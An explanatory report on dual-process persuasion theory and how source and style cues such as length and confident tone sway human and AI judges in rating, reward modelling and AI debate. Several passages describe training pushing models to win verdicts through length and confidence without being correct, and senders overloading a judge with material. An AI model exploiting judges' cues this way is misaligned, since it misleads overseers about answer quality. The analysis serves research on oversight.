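# Dual-process persuasion theory and when source and style cues decide a judge's verdict

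## The two theories and the judge they are applied to

Dual-process theories of persuasion describe when people judge a claim by its arguments and when they judge it by something easier to notice, such as who made it or how confident it sounds. Social psychologists developed them in the late 1970s and 1980s to explain how people respond to speeches, advertisements and policy proposals. The theories are relevant to AI because developers depend on people, and increasingly on language models, to judge what AI systems write.

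A paid rater might have to choose between two AI answers to a question about whether a patient can safely combine two medicines. One answer is correct and consists of two plain sentences. The other is wrong, but it fills a page, sounds confident and mentions clinical guidelines. The rater has a few minutes and no medical training. If she works through the pharmacology, she may find the mistake in the long answer. If she doesn't, she may well choose it because it is longer and sounds more confident.

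In this report, a judge is any person or model that decides which answer or debater is right, or how good an answer is.

### Why AI oversight needs judges

Training on human feedback is the most familiar use of such judges. Raters compare pairs of a language model's answers to the same question. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

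In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate is meant to let a judge who couldn't solve the problem alone tell which side has the better case, since each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

Language models also act as judges, mostly because people are slow and expensive. A fast AI judge is a language model that gives its verdict after little or no reasoning. Developers can instead give the model a larger reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning text it may produce before answering.

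A single bad verdict does little harm in any of these arrangements, but training on thousands of them can. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but if raters favour the longer answer whenever they are unsure, their mistakes all push the same way and the reward model will give longer answers higher scores. Because the training data record that the longer answer won but not why, even a slight bias in the verdicts can train the model to write longer and more confident answers without being right more often.

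### The confusion the theories were meant to clear up

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced many conflicting findings. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, report that nearly every variable studied increased persuasion in some situations, had no effect in others and reduced it in still others. Their example is the source's expertise, which ought to have had a simple effect but produced all three results, and nobody could predict when each would occur.

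Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (ELM) grew out of the question of why some changes of opinion last and others fade. "Elaboration" means careful thinking about information relevant to the issue. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that people form opinions by two routes. On the central route, a person weighs the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, a simple feature of the situation, such as an attractive speaker, changes the person's mind without their weighing the arguments. They expected opinions formed on the central route to last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against counterarguments.

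Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, which became the heuristic-systematic model (HSM). In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) disputed the assumption, common in earlier work, that a speaker's credibility persuades by changing how well people take in the arguments or how readily they accept them. She pointed out that a person can accept a conclusion without accepting, or even absorbing, the arguments for it. One experiment she cites found that fast talkers seemed more credible and persuaded more, but found no evidence that speed changed comprehension or kept listeners from thinking up objections. Perhaps the listeners simply relied on how credible the speaker seemed. Chaiken called this heuristic processing and contrasted it with systematic processing, in which people try to understand and evaluate the arguments.

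A 1970 study by Rhine and Severance shows how this kind of theory can make sense of a messy literature. Petty and Cacioppo list it among the cases where expertise had no effect. Chaiken cites it as showing that source credibility affected persuasion when people had little involvement in the issue but not when they had a lot. The study gives no usable answer to whether credibility persuades in general, but the answer is fairly clear once you account for how much the audience cared.

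The ELM's central route and the HSM's systematic processing are both forms of scrutiny, meaning effortful examination of the arguments. Most of the two theories' claims about judges concern what causes scrutiny and what happens without it.

### Cues

A cue is a feature that can sway a verdict without the judge examining the arguments. It is called a peripheral cue in the ELM and a heuristic cue in the HSM. A source cue is information about who made the claim, such as a credential or a label naming the author. A style cue is a feature of the presentation, such as length, fluency or a confident tone. The long answer about the medicines has several style cues in its favour, and its mention of clinical guidelines also lends it some authority.

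In the HSM, cues work through rules that people have learned from experience. Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength" as examples. People may apply such a rule deliberately or without noticing. The ELM also includes cues that work without a rule, as when pleasant music makes a listener feel warmer toward a product.

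Whether something is a cue depends on how the judge uses it. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with mountain scenery and a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. Older smokers worried about their health might find information worth weighing in the reasons, while teenage non-smokers might be impressed merely by how many there are. The length of an AI answer is ambiguous in the same way. A rater who prefers a longer answer because the extra paragraphs contain a needed warning has responded to an argument, and a rater who prefers it only because it is longer has responded to a cue, but their verdicts look identical in the data.

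### Motivation and ability

The two theories agree that a judge needs both motivation and ability to scrutinize arguments. Motivation here means how much the judge wants an accurate verdict. Ability means having the time, attention and knowledge to examine the arguments.

Petty and Cacioppo distinguish motivation from ability by whether a factor works through a person's intentions. Personal relevance affects motivation, because people try harder on questions that affect them. Distraction, a hard-to-follow message and missing background knowledge affect ability, because they limit what a person can do however hard she tries. Someone who is able but unmotivated will scrutinize the arguments very little. If she is motivated but lacks the ability, she will want to examine them but fail, and may have to rely on cues.

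They illustrate this with two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and relates each question to what she knows. The other doesn't care or doesn't know the material, and relies on rules such as "a" seldom being correct or "c" having already come up twice. Indifference and ignorance lead to the same behaviour but need different remedies, which makes things harder for anyone running a rating operation. Better pay might help a bored rater, but it won't teach pharmacology to the one judging the medicines question. An extra ten minutes won't either, unless she can use them to look things up.

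The second student may also be working hard. Petty and Cacioppo explicitly distinguish mental effort from scrutiny of the arguments. A person can think at length about whether a speaker is arguing against his own interests, and so deserves trust, and still be on the peripheral route, because none of that thinking concerns the merits of the arguments. A slow verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge examined those merits carefully.

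Chaiken and Ledgerwood add two motives to the HSM besides the desire to be accurate: defending an opinion one already holds and making a good impression on others. The second could plausibly apply to a rater whose employer checks her verdicts against her colleagues'. She has a reason to think hard about which answer they will choose, which may not be the right one.

### Where the two theories differ

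The HSM lets both processes run at once. The ELM, as Petty and Cacioppo described it in 1986, doesn't treat its two routes as mutually exclusive either. It is often said to do so, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood 
contrast the two theories this way.

Petty and Cacioppo's chapter describes a continuum, from no thought about the relevant information to complete elaboration of every argument. Their sixth postulate is that cues become "relatively more important determinants of persuasion" as motivation or ability falls, and relatively less important as scrutiny rises. A cue that has become less important can still have some influence. When Petty and Cacioppo call the routes "qualitatively distinct", they are describing the extremes of the continuum. Their flow chart may contribute to the misreading that the routes are strict alternatives, because it puts a reader who lacks motivation or ability on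 a separate branch.

O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, also treats the two routes as convenient extremes and expects a mixture of them in between. He sees the theories' real disagreement as whether arguments and cues must trade off. In the ELM, the more a judge's verdict depends on her examination of the arguments, the less it depends on cues. In the HSM, that tradeoff is only one possible outcome. A cue may also add to the arguments' effect when it agrees with them, or change how the judge interprets them.

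Suppose the rater with the medicines question now has the training and time to read both answers closely. The ELM's tradeoff implies that the long answer's confident tone will influence her less than before. Under the HSM, the tone could still lead her to expect a sound argument and give an unclear step the benefit of the doubt. The theories partly overlap here, because Petty and Cacioppo also allow a variable to bias the thoughts a person has while scrutinising a message. They differ most clearly on whether a cue still has an effect of its own when it and good arguments favour the same verdict.

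The HSM also has a sufficiency threshold, the confidence a judge wants before settling on a verdict. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) observe that, despite their differences, the two theories both assume two qualitatively different routes or modes. Some psychologists dispute that assumption.

### When following a cue is sensible

Neither theory implies that scrutiny is good judging and reliance on cues is a lapse. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that people learn to trust experts because experts tend to be correct. O'Keefe goes further and argues that relying on credibility or consensus without examining the arguments can be rational, because nobody can investigate everything, knowledge is specialised, and careful reasoning goes wrong too. Chaiken is more wary. She grants that cues save effort, but warns that relying on them too much will lead people to wrongly accept some conclusions and wrongly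 reject others.

Who is right in a given case depends largely on cue validity, meaning how often the side that a cue favours is in fact right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longer of two answers is correct in 70% of the pairs a rater sees, and that on this difficult subject her own careful reading finds the correct answer 65% of the time. She would do better to pick the longer answer every time. (Better still would be to combine the two, if she can.)

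AI training complicates this, because the verdicts feed back into the answers. If developers train a model on this rater's choices, it may learn to write long answers whether or not they are correct. The cue validity of length could then fall towards 50%, where her habit of preferring longer answers would do no better than chance. An expert's credentials don't usually lose their value because one listener trusted them, so the case for relying on cues is weaker here than in the everyday situations O'Keefe has in mind.

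### Attitudes and correct verdicts

The largest gap between the original theories and AI oversight is in what people judged. The early experiments measured attitudes, which Petty and Cacioppo define as general evaluations of people, objects and issues. Chaiken asked students whether people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, and whether their university should switch to a trimester system. In later studies, people judged a proposal for comprehensive exams and a new telephone answering machine. The usual result was a shift on a rating scale, with no answer key to check it against.

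Petty and Cacioppo's first postulate is that people want to hold correct attitudes. Petty and Cacioppo add that attitudes can't be correct "in any absolute sense", and that people judge them against standards that vary from person to person. Chaiken's wording is closer to the rater's situation, since she describes readers trying to assess whether a message is valid, but her experiments still recorded how far readers agreed with the message.

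An oversight verdict usually has a right answer, such as whether the two medicines are safe together or whether a program passes its tests. The older experiments are a closer match for the exceptions, such as which of two poems is better. Where there is a right answer, a finding that some feature moves people's opinions is a reason to expect it to move verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts become more accurate.

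In dual-process persuasion experiments, researchers tested messages in advance and called an argument strong if it evoked favourable thoughts in people who read it carefully, which is different from checking whether it was sound. O'Keefe objects that this leaves out any independent standard of good argument, though he adds that the "strong" messages do look better by ordinary standards, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources. That may have been good enough for a debate about exam policy. It is less reassuring for an AI answer, where a false argument can be made well enough that a careful reader without specialist knowledge finds nothing wrong with it. That argument is strong by the experimenters' definition, and closer scrutiny would make such a reader more likely to accept it.

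## When a judge stops checking

The HSM has an explicit rule for when a judge starts scrutiny and when she stops. The ELM describes what makes scrutiny more or less likely, but it has no comparable rule for when she has done enough.

### The HSM's stopping rule

The rule combines two principles. Under the least-effort principle, people try to judge as efficiently as they can, so other things equal they would rather use a cue than examine arguments. The sufficiency principle limits this because, as Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain, people sometimes want to be surer than a cue can make them and will work harder to get there. The rule compares this desired confidence, called the sufficiency threshold, with their actual confidence so far.

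The rater with the two answers about medicines notices that one is longer and mentions clinical guidelines, which makes her fairly confident that it is the better answer. If she is already as confident as she wants to be, she submits her verdict. Otherwise, she examines the arguments until she reaches that level of confidence or runs out of time, attention or knowledge.

The gap between the confidence a judge wants and the confidence she has can be wide because she wants a lot or because she has very little. Telling her that a patient will act on the answer should raise the confidence she wants. Giving her two answers of the same length and tone should lower the confidence she has, since there is no obvious cue to rely on. The theory predicts more scrutiny in both cases, if she is capable of it. If she reaches the limit of her ability before the gap closes, she has to rely mostly on the cue.

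A strong cue can therefore prevent scrutiny altogether. If length and guidelines alone take the rater past her threshold, she has no reason to read the pharmacology. Whether she stops there depends on how much she trusts the cue, and she may trust it more than it deserves. Her mistake is also hard for her to discover, because the flaw that would have lowered her confidence is in the text she didn't examine.

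In a 1991 study, Maheswaran and Chaiken told people what others thought before they read a message that either agreed or clashed with those opinions. People who believed the task was important examined the message closely in both cases. People who believed it was unimportant did so only when the message clashed with the opinions. This fits the sufficiency principle well, since a clash lowers actual confidence even in someone who doesn't want much of it.

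An unmotivated reader, though, has to at least skim the message to notice that it clashes with anything, so people can't use cues alone until the cues prove insufficient. A rater who skims might notice an error in an answer's opening sentence and then read the rest properly, but she would miss an error in the fourth paragraph.

### A model with one cue and one check

The HSM doesn't quantify confidence, but a simple decision model can illustrate when checking is worthwhile. All of the model's numbers are invented.

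A judge has to choose between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. A free cue, such as length, favours the correct answer with probability v. She can also make a check, such as working through the pharmacology, which picks the correct answer with probability q. Both probabilities are at least 0.50, and the check's errors are independent of the cue's. If the check agrees with the cue, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that they are both right:

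vq / [vq + (1 − v)(1 − q)]

If they disagree, the probability that the check is right is:

(1 − v)q / [(1 − v)q + v(1 − q)]

The second expression is above one half only when q is greater than v. A check that is less reliable than the cue can make the judge more or less confident, but it can't overturn the cue.

Suppose v is 0.70. If q is 0.60, a check that agrees with the cue raises her confidence in the cue's side from 0.70 to about 0.78. A check that disagrees lowers it to about 0.61, so the cue's side is still more likely to be right. She gives the same verdict whatever she finds, so the effort of checking doesn't improve her accuracy.

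If q is 0.80, she should go with the check whenever the two disagree, which raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%. The check is worth doing only if (q − v) times her stake is greater than its cost, where her stake is how much more a right verdict is worth to her than a wrong one. A five-minute check at $15 an hour costs $1.25 of her time and adds 10 percentage points of accuracy, so her stake has to be more than $12.50.

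That is 50 minutes' pay riding on a single comparison. The developer may care that much about the verdict, but the relevant stake is the rater's own. If she is paid by the task and nobody looks at her mistakes, skipping the check is the sensible thing for her to do, even if she is perfectly capable of making it. (If she is paid by the hour, the five minutes cost her no money, but they still cost her effort and perhaps some trouble over her output.)

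The rule that q must exceed v depends on every check being equally reliable, and real checks often aren't. A rater might find a decisive error, such as a dose that contradicts the label, in 20% of cases and have to toss a coin in the rest. Her checks would then be right 60% of the time, compared with 70% for a cue. But if she followed the check when it was decisive and the cue when it wasn't, she would be right 20% + (80% × 0.70), or 76%, of the time. So a rater with poor average accuracy may still be worth having if she can tell when she has found a decisive error.

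### Checking until confident

Suppose the judge has a desired confidence of 0.90, as in the HSM, and her check has accuracy q = 0.80. The cue takes her confidence to 0.70. If the check agrees with the cue, her confidence rises to about 0.903 and she stops. If it disagrees, she now favours the other answer with a confidence of only 0.63, which is further from 0.90 than she was before the check.

If she can make further independent checks, she will continue. A second check against the cue brings her to about 0.87, which still isn't enough for her to stop, and a third brings her to about 0.96. A check that goes the other way cancels an earlier one. She therefore accepts the cue's side as soon as the checks in its favour outnumber those against it by one, but accepts the other side only when the checks against the cue lead by three.

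This lopsided standard is reasonable as long as the cue is right 70% of the time, because the judge already has evidence for one side and so demands more from the other. Her verdicts are then right about 92% of the time.

It also requires independent checks, and rereading the same paragraph probably doesn't qualify. If the confident tone that served as the cue also makes a bad step look sound, the check partly repeats the cue, and agreement between the two should give her less than 0.903.

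### When training spreads the cue

Now suppose training on such verdicts has put the cue on right and wrong answers alike, so that v falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Real training might weaken a cue only partly.

If both answers are now equally long and equally confident, the cue favours neither, and a judge who notices this will have a wide confidence gap and a reason to read them. It is more dangerous when one answer is still visibly longer but length is no longer related to correctness. The judge sees no change, so she keeps trusting the longer answer with 0.70 confidence. The table gives the accuracy of a judge who holds that belief throughout.

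| What the judge does | Accuracy when v is 0.70 | Accuracy when v is 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the cue without checking | 70% | 50% |
| Checks once at q = 0.60 and keeps to the cue if they disagree | 70% | 50% |
| Checks once at q = 0.80 and follows the check | 80% | 80% |
| Repeats independent checks at q = 0.80 until 90% confident | 92% | 87% |

The judge who checks at q = 0.60 falls to chance, just like the judge who never checks. She would be right 60% of the time if she relied on her own reading, but she overrules it because she still trusts length, a trust that used to be justified.

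A single check at 0.80 protects the judge who makes it, but she may not think it worth making. Checking now raises her accuracy by 30 points, so it is worth doing at any stake above about $4.17. She still believes it adds only 10 points, so she checks only when the stake is above $12.50. At stakes between those amounts, she skips checks that are worth making.

The persistent checker in the last row loses only about five points, but her mistakes are no longer spread evenly between the two answers. She still accepts the longer answer once it leads by one check, but accepts the shorter one only once it leads by three. When the cue carries no information, about 95% of her errors favour the longer answer. If developers trained a model on her verdicts, they would still reward length, even though she works hard and is usually right.

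### What happens when the author can respond

The quality of a judge's check depends partly on whether the author has made the argument easy to examine, though the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Modes of Communication* (2004) builds an economic model in which explaining and understanding both take effort. It draws directly on Petty and Cacioppo and on Chaiken.

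A sender recommends a proposal and a receiver decides whether to accept it. The sender gains from any accepted proposal, but the receiver gains only from a good one and is harmed by a bad one. The chance that the receiver understands the proposal is the sender's effort multiplied by his own, so if either makes no effort, the other's is wasted. Before reading anything, the receiver assigns some probability to the proposal being good. In the model, this probability measures how well the two parties' interests align.

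Suppose a judge gains 10 from accepting a good proposal and loses 30 from accepting a bad one. Accepting a proposal unread then breaks even when it has a 75% chance of being good. Below that, he accepts only what he has understood to be good, so the sender has to explain her proposal. Above it, he accepts without reading, and a sender who doesn't know whether her proposal suits him stops explaining it, because anything he learned could only lead him to reject it.

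More trust can hurt the receiver. When his trust is just below 75%, he does fairly well because he acts only on proposals he has understood. Just above 75%, he approves every proposal without checking it, and his average gain is close to zero.

Dewatripont and Tirole then add cues about the sender's credibility. They find that bad news about the sender reduces scrutiny, because the proposal is less likely to be worth the effort of understanding it. Good news increases scrutiny for the opposite reason, until the receiver is willing to rubber-stamp the proposal and stops scrutinizing it. With the numbers above, a credential that raised the receiver's estimate from 50% to 65% would make him read more carefully, and one that raised it to 85% would stop him from reading.

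This collapse happens only in what they call supervisory decisions, where the receiver can approve something without understanding it. A journal editor deciding whether to accept a theorem can do this, and so can a paid rater. But a mathematician who wants to generalise the theorem has to follow the proof, however much she trusts its author. If this carries over to AI answers, people who have to use an answer, for example by modifying its code, will probably scrutinise it more than people who only have to score it.

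The model also offers a partial remedy. If the sender knows whether the proposal is good, the receiver can treat a failure to explain it as a bad sign and refuse anything he doesn't understand. When trust is moderately high, this expectation can sustain itself. Senders with good proposals explain them to avoid refusal, so a missing explanation suggests a bad proposal. When trust is higher still, the receiver would rather approve the proposal without understanding it than make the effort. A rating guideline that said "don't approve an argument you couldn't follow" would be an attempt to create the same expectation, but raters would have to follow it even for answers they were already inclined to believe.

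Senders can get around this by explaining too much. Dewatripont and Tirole give the example of patent attorneys who cite masses of slightly relevant patents so that a hurried examiner won't concentrate on the closest ones. Saying very little would arouse suspicion, but a large pile of material might just mean the case is complicated.

In their worked example, the receiver has time to read only one document. Some good proposals take one document to explain and others take two, and a sender with a bad proposal always sends two. With the same payoffs of 10 and −30, and 90% of proposals good, the receiver should approve a two-document proposal he can't evaluate if at least a third of the good ones need two documents. Overloading him therefore works only when good proposals often take a lot of explaining. That seems to be true in medicine and software, where a page-long answer could use up a rater's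 five minutes without looking evasive.

Dewatripont and Tirole say that experiments in social psychology strongly support their results about effort. But they built the model with those experiments in mind, so the fit is a weaker test than a new prediction would have been. They also assume that cues take little effort to read, though they concede that some take more. An economist, for instance, would have to work to judge an anthropologist's CV, and a rater without medical training may find it just as hard to tell a serious clinical guideline from an obscure one.

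### The ELM in equations

Mosler (2006), in *Better Be Convincing or Better Be Stylish*, turned the ELM into a mathematical model to simulate how a minority in a small group might win over the majority. Most quantities run from 0 to 10. Motivation equals personal relevance, and ability equals knowledge × (1 − distraction/10). The starting level of scrutiny is the square root of their product.

A rater with a relevance of 9, a knowledge of 8 and a distraction of 5 would have an ability of 4 and a scrutiny level of 6. The arguments would get 60% of the weight in changing her opinion and the cues 40%. With a knowledge of 0, her scrutiny would be 0 however motivated she was, and only the cues would count. This reflects Petty and Cacioppo's claim that scrutiny needs both motivation and ability.

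Mosler also lets a favourable cue increase scrutiny, with the largest effect in the middle of the scale and none at either end. For the rater just described, a cue rated 9 would raise her scrutiny from 6 to 7.6.

His equations don't include the effort of scrutiny or a point at which scrutiny stops. They represent an argument's quality and how well it fits what the agent already thinks, but not whether it is true. They can predict how far an opinion moves, but not whether a judge gets the answer right or whether another five minutes of checking would help her.

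A Bayesian model does account for truth. Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested one in which people always weigh both the argument and the reliability of its source, much as the judge above combines her check with her cue. In their study, 260 people read about characters choosing headphones, hiking shoes, a stock or a racehorse, and estimated how likely each character was to take someone's advice. Each character's motivation and ability were either both high or both low.

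Argument quality and source reliability affected the estimates in both groups. Adding the character's motivation and ability to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 55% to 56%. Madsen and Wong conclude that the results support the Bayesian model and challenge the ELM.

The first half of that conclusion is more convincing than the second. Participants predicted how someone else would react, and those who read about an unmotivated character may still have read carefully themselves. Madsen and Wong acknowledge that third-person stories may be a poor way to vary scrutiny. They also take the ELM to predict that arguments matter only when scrutiny is high and sources only when it is low. That is stricter than the gradual tradeoff described in Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 chapter.

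### Where the psychology and the optimising model part

An optimising judge and an HSM judge both look at the cue first. The HSM judge does so because it is easier. For an optimising judge, such as the receiver in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, it is also good planning, because he can use the cue to decide how much effort the argument deserves. After that, the two judges can behave quite differently.

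The optimiser values a check only if it might change her verdict, while the HSM judge checks in order to feel sure. With v at 0.70 and q at 0.60, the optimiser won't make a single check, but an HSM judge who wants 0.90 confidence will start checking and would need four agreeing results in a row to reach it. An HSM judge content with 0.70 stops at the cue, even when the optimiser would go on to make an available five-minute check with q = 0.95, as she would at any stake above $5.

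One could remove this difference by letting desired confidence depend on how much effort the available checks take and how good they are. The HSM already lets desired confidence rise with the importance of the task. But if it can be set after the fact to match whatever the judge did, the stopping rule predicts nothing, so a fair test needs a separate measure of how confident she wanted to be.

The models also make opposite predictions about a cue that is good but not conclusive. In the HSM it narrows the confidence gap and so should reduce scrutiny, whereas in Dewatripont and Tirole's model it increases scrutiny. I suspect much of this difference comes from the kind of decision being made. Their receiver says no by default, so a promising cue gives him a reason to check. A rater choosing between two answers has no such default, and the cue already points her to a verdict. The HSM's prediction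 therefore seems to fit paired comparisons better, while Dewatripont and Tirole's seems to fit decisions to approve or reject a single answer.

Judges depart most clearly from optimising when they ignore how reliable a cue is. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues, who told students that 80% of their peers supported, or opposed, a plan for comprehensive exams. Some students were told that the figure came from a poll of 1,000 students, and others that it came from a poll of ten. Students whom the plan would affect gave the larger poll more weight, while both polls swayed the others about equally.

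An optimal judge would have taken the poll's size into account, since noticing it takes almost no effort. The cue-and-check model assumes that a judge who relies on a cue knows roughly how reliable it is, but the unmotivated students ignored clear evidence of reliability. A rater whose favourite cue has been losing validity over months of training has no comparable figure showing how reliable the cue is.

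## How motivation changes what decides the verdict

In the poll experiment by Darke and colleagues, students gave the larger poll more weight only if the exam plan would affect them, as both theories would predict. Researchers first found evidence for this effect of motivation in experiments in the early 1980s. In each, they gave some students a reason to care about a question, gave the others little or none, and compared what changed their minds.

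### Chaiken's two experiments

Chaiken told students at the University of Massachusetts that they would return for a second session to be interviewed about either sleep habits or the trimester system and then discuss that topic in a group. No second session took place. As a supposed example of such an interview, she had them read one in which a university administrator argued for much less sleep or for trimesters. Some students read about the topic they expected to discuss, so their opinion had consequences for them. The others read about the other topic.

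The administrator first described undergraduates as either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. He then gave either six arguments or two for his position. Chaiken measured each reader's opinion on a 15-point scale and compared it with the average among students who hadn't read about that topic. The table gives the average shift towards the administrator's position among the 183 students she analysed.

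| | Likable, six arguments | Likable, two arguments | Unlikable, six arguments | Unlikable, two arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High consequences | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Low consequences | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments moved opinion about 1.7 points further than two, while the speaker's likability made no significant difference. Among students who did not expect to discuss it, a likable speaker moved opinion about 1.4 points further than an unlikable one, and the extra arguments had no significant effect. These planned comparisons all matched Chaiken's predictions.

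These results don't establish that motivation made the difference, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups hardly differ. The extra arguments still moved the low-consequences students by about 0.8 points, and Chaiken's test of whether 1.7 is reliably more than 0.8 gave p = .24. The matching test for likability gave p = .25. If motivation had no effect, gaps at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time.

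Among the high-consequences students, likability made a difference of 1.7 points when the administrator gave two arguments and a small difference in the opposite direction when he gave six, which the averages hide. This may be noise, or two arguments may not have been enough to settle the question, so careful readers relied on their opinion of the speaker.

Chaiken had other evidence that the high-consequences students examined the arguments. An experimenter secretly timed their reading, and they took significantly longer than the others, though Chaiken doesn't report by how much. They also recalled more arguments, an average of 2.40 against 1.98. Finally, in a thought-listing task, students had three minutes to write down their thoughts, and two raters sorted each thought by whether it concerned the message or its source and whether it was favourable. The high-consequences students listed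 relatively more thoughts about the message (p = .06). Their favourable thoughts about it also correlated more strongly with how far their opinions shifted (0.41, against 0.20 in the other group).

People listed their thoughts afterward, so some of those thoughts may have occurred to them only while they were trying to fill the three minutes. The reading times don't have that problem, but they measure how much effort people made, not what they focused on.

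It's also unclear which cue the low-consequences students were using. They also rated the likable administrator as more expert and trustworthy, and their opinions followed his perceived expertise more closely than his attractiveness. Chaiken concludes that if they used a simple rule, it was probably about expertise. A friendly tone in an AI answer might likewise work by making the answer seem competent.

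About ten days later, a caller posing as a campus pollster asked the students for their opinions again. The shift held up among high-consequences students, going from 2.48 to 2.78 points for the likable speaker and from 1.88 to 1.54 for the unlikable one. Among low-consequences students who had read the likable speaker, it fell from 2.59 to 1.65. This is the main early evidence that opinions based on cues fade faster, but the fading does little to help a developer, because a rater's verdict enters the training data immediately and stays there even if she would be less sure of it the following week.

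Chaiken's second experiment did produce a significant interaction. Eighty University of Toronto students read a speech in favour of trimesters, which would start either in 1981 or in 1985, when most of the students would presumably have left. The speech gave either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker. With the 1981 date, the unlikable speaker's five arguments shifted opinion by 3.73 points and the likable speaker's single argument by 2.78. With the 1985 date, the five arguments shifted opinion by 2.18 points and the single argument by 4.68.

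But the likable speaker always gave one argument and the unlikable speaker always gave five, so we can't tell from the result whether a personal stake made the arguments matter more, the speaker matter less, or both.

Chaiken also asked these students how far they generally agreed with people they liked. Students who had a stake and had read the single argument reported the most agreement on average. She tentatively suggests that they found one argument too little to go on and also relied on the speaker, which would also explain the odd result with two arguments in the first experiment. If so, a motivated rater may rely on cues when an answer is brief, like the correct answer in the earlier medicines example, which is two plain sentences long.

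### Varying the quality of the arguments

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, noticed another problem with Chaiken's design. A reader can see that there are six arguments without thinking about any of them, so the students with more at stake may have switched from relying on the speaker to relying on the number of arguments.

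Petty and his co-authors played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording which proposed that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major. Some students heard that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years. The proposal came from either a class at a local high school or a national commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor. Every version gave eight arguments, which were strong in some versions and weak in others. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. A weak one was that a friend of the proposal's author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

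Argument quality mattered significantly more to students whom the exam might affect (p < .02), and the source mattered significantly more to those it wouldn't (p < .05). Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who heard no message. Only two groups ended up significantly more favourable to the exam than these 18, and both consisted of students who might have had to sit it and heard strong arguments. These students seem to have weighed the arguments with an open mind, since students protecting their own interests would have found reasons to object.

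Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, repeated the design with an advertisement for an invented brand of disposable razor, which 160 students saw in a booklet of twelve advertisements. To give some students a stake, the researchers told them that they could choose a razor to take home and that the new brand would soon be on sale locally. They told the others that they could choose a toothpaste and that the razor was being tested only on the East Coast. The advertisement showed either two sports stars or two ordinary people from Bakersfield, California. The strong version claimed that the razor gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, and the weak version said that the razor floats.

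The table compares the three experiments in standard deviations. The figures for the razor study come from each group's average and standard deviation, and those for the exam study come from its standardised scores. Chaiken's are rough estimates from her test statistics.

| Experiment | Effect of arguments, high stake | Effect of arguments, low stake | Effect of source, high stake | Effect of source, low stake |
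| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chaiken, first experiment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Petty and colleagues, exam proposal | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Petty and colleagues, razor advertisement | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The pattern is the same each time and is strong in the two experiments that varied argument quality, but it is a matter of degree. Argument quality had a statistically significant effect of 0.5 even among students with no stake in the razor, so they noticed that some of the arguments were weak.

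The razor study provides less evidence about what the students were thinking. They listed barely more than one thought each about the product, and neither that number nor their recall of the arguments depended on whether they had a stake. Petty and colleagues attribute this to timing, because the students listed their thoughts only after seeing all twelve advertisements. They may well be right, but the evidence that a stake increased scrutiny still comes mostly from the effect of argument quality.

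The bigger limitation for AI oversight is that the arguments were easy to judge. Anyone who stops to think can see that floating is a poor reason to buy a razor. The students needed little more than a reason to pay attention, so these experiments don't show how motivation affects a rater who lacks the knowledge to find the mistake.

### Watching two people talk

The students in all three experiments judged a single speaker, whereas a debate judge has two. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* (1983) reports the early experiments closest to that situation. In two experiments with 146 students in total, observers watched a conversation in which one speaker was more visually prominent than the other. People tend to give a prominent speaker more credit for what happens in a conversation, even though visual prominence has nothing to do with who has the better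 case.

In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether the issue would affect the observers personally. In the second, they compared observers who were already more involved in the issue with those who were less involved. In both experiments, a speaker's prominence swayed the less involved observers, while the more involved observers' ratings reflected the arguments, regardless of which speaker stood out.

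That is encouraging for debate, but the researchers had expected involved observers to turn their attention to arguments that fitted their existing attitudes. An observer who ignores the seating plan to listen for points she already agrees with is responding to arguments, but she is still a biased judge.

Careful thinking does not always remove the effect of a speaker's prominence. Briggs and Lassiter (1994), in *More Evidence for the Robustness of Salience Effects*, expected prominence to have no influence on people who are inclined to think things through, but it influenced them too. Their observers judged how influential each speaker was, not whose arguments were better, which may explain why the two sets of results conflict. If so, the wording of the question matters for debates between AI systems. A judge asked "Who won?" could pick whoever dominated the exchange, so "Which answer is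 correct?" might be safer.

### What the judge wants

In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) combined 38 studies and found that researchers had been using "involvement" for three motives with different effects.

In one group of studies, the issue touched people's values, as abortion or arms control might. People whose values were more involved were less persuaded, by about half a standard deviation. Strong arguments reduced their resistance but did not eliminate it. This kind of involvement is close to what the heuristic-systematic model (HSM) describes as the motive to defend an existing opinion.

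In another group of studies, the issue affected something people hoped to get or avoid, such as an exam or a purchase. More involved people were more persuaded by strong arguments (by 0.31 standard deviations) and less persuaded by weak ones (by 0.26), as we would expect if they read carefully because they wanted to be right.

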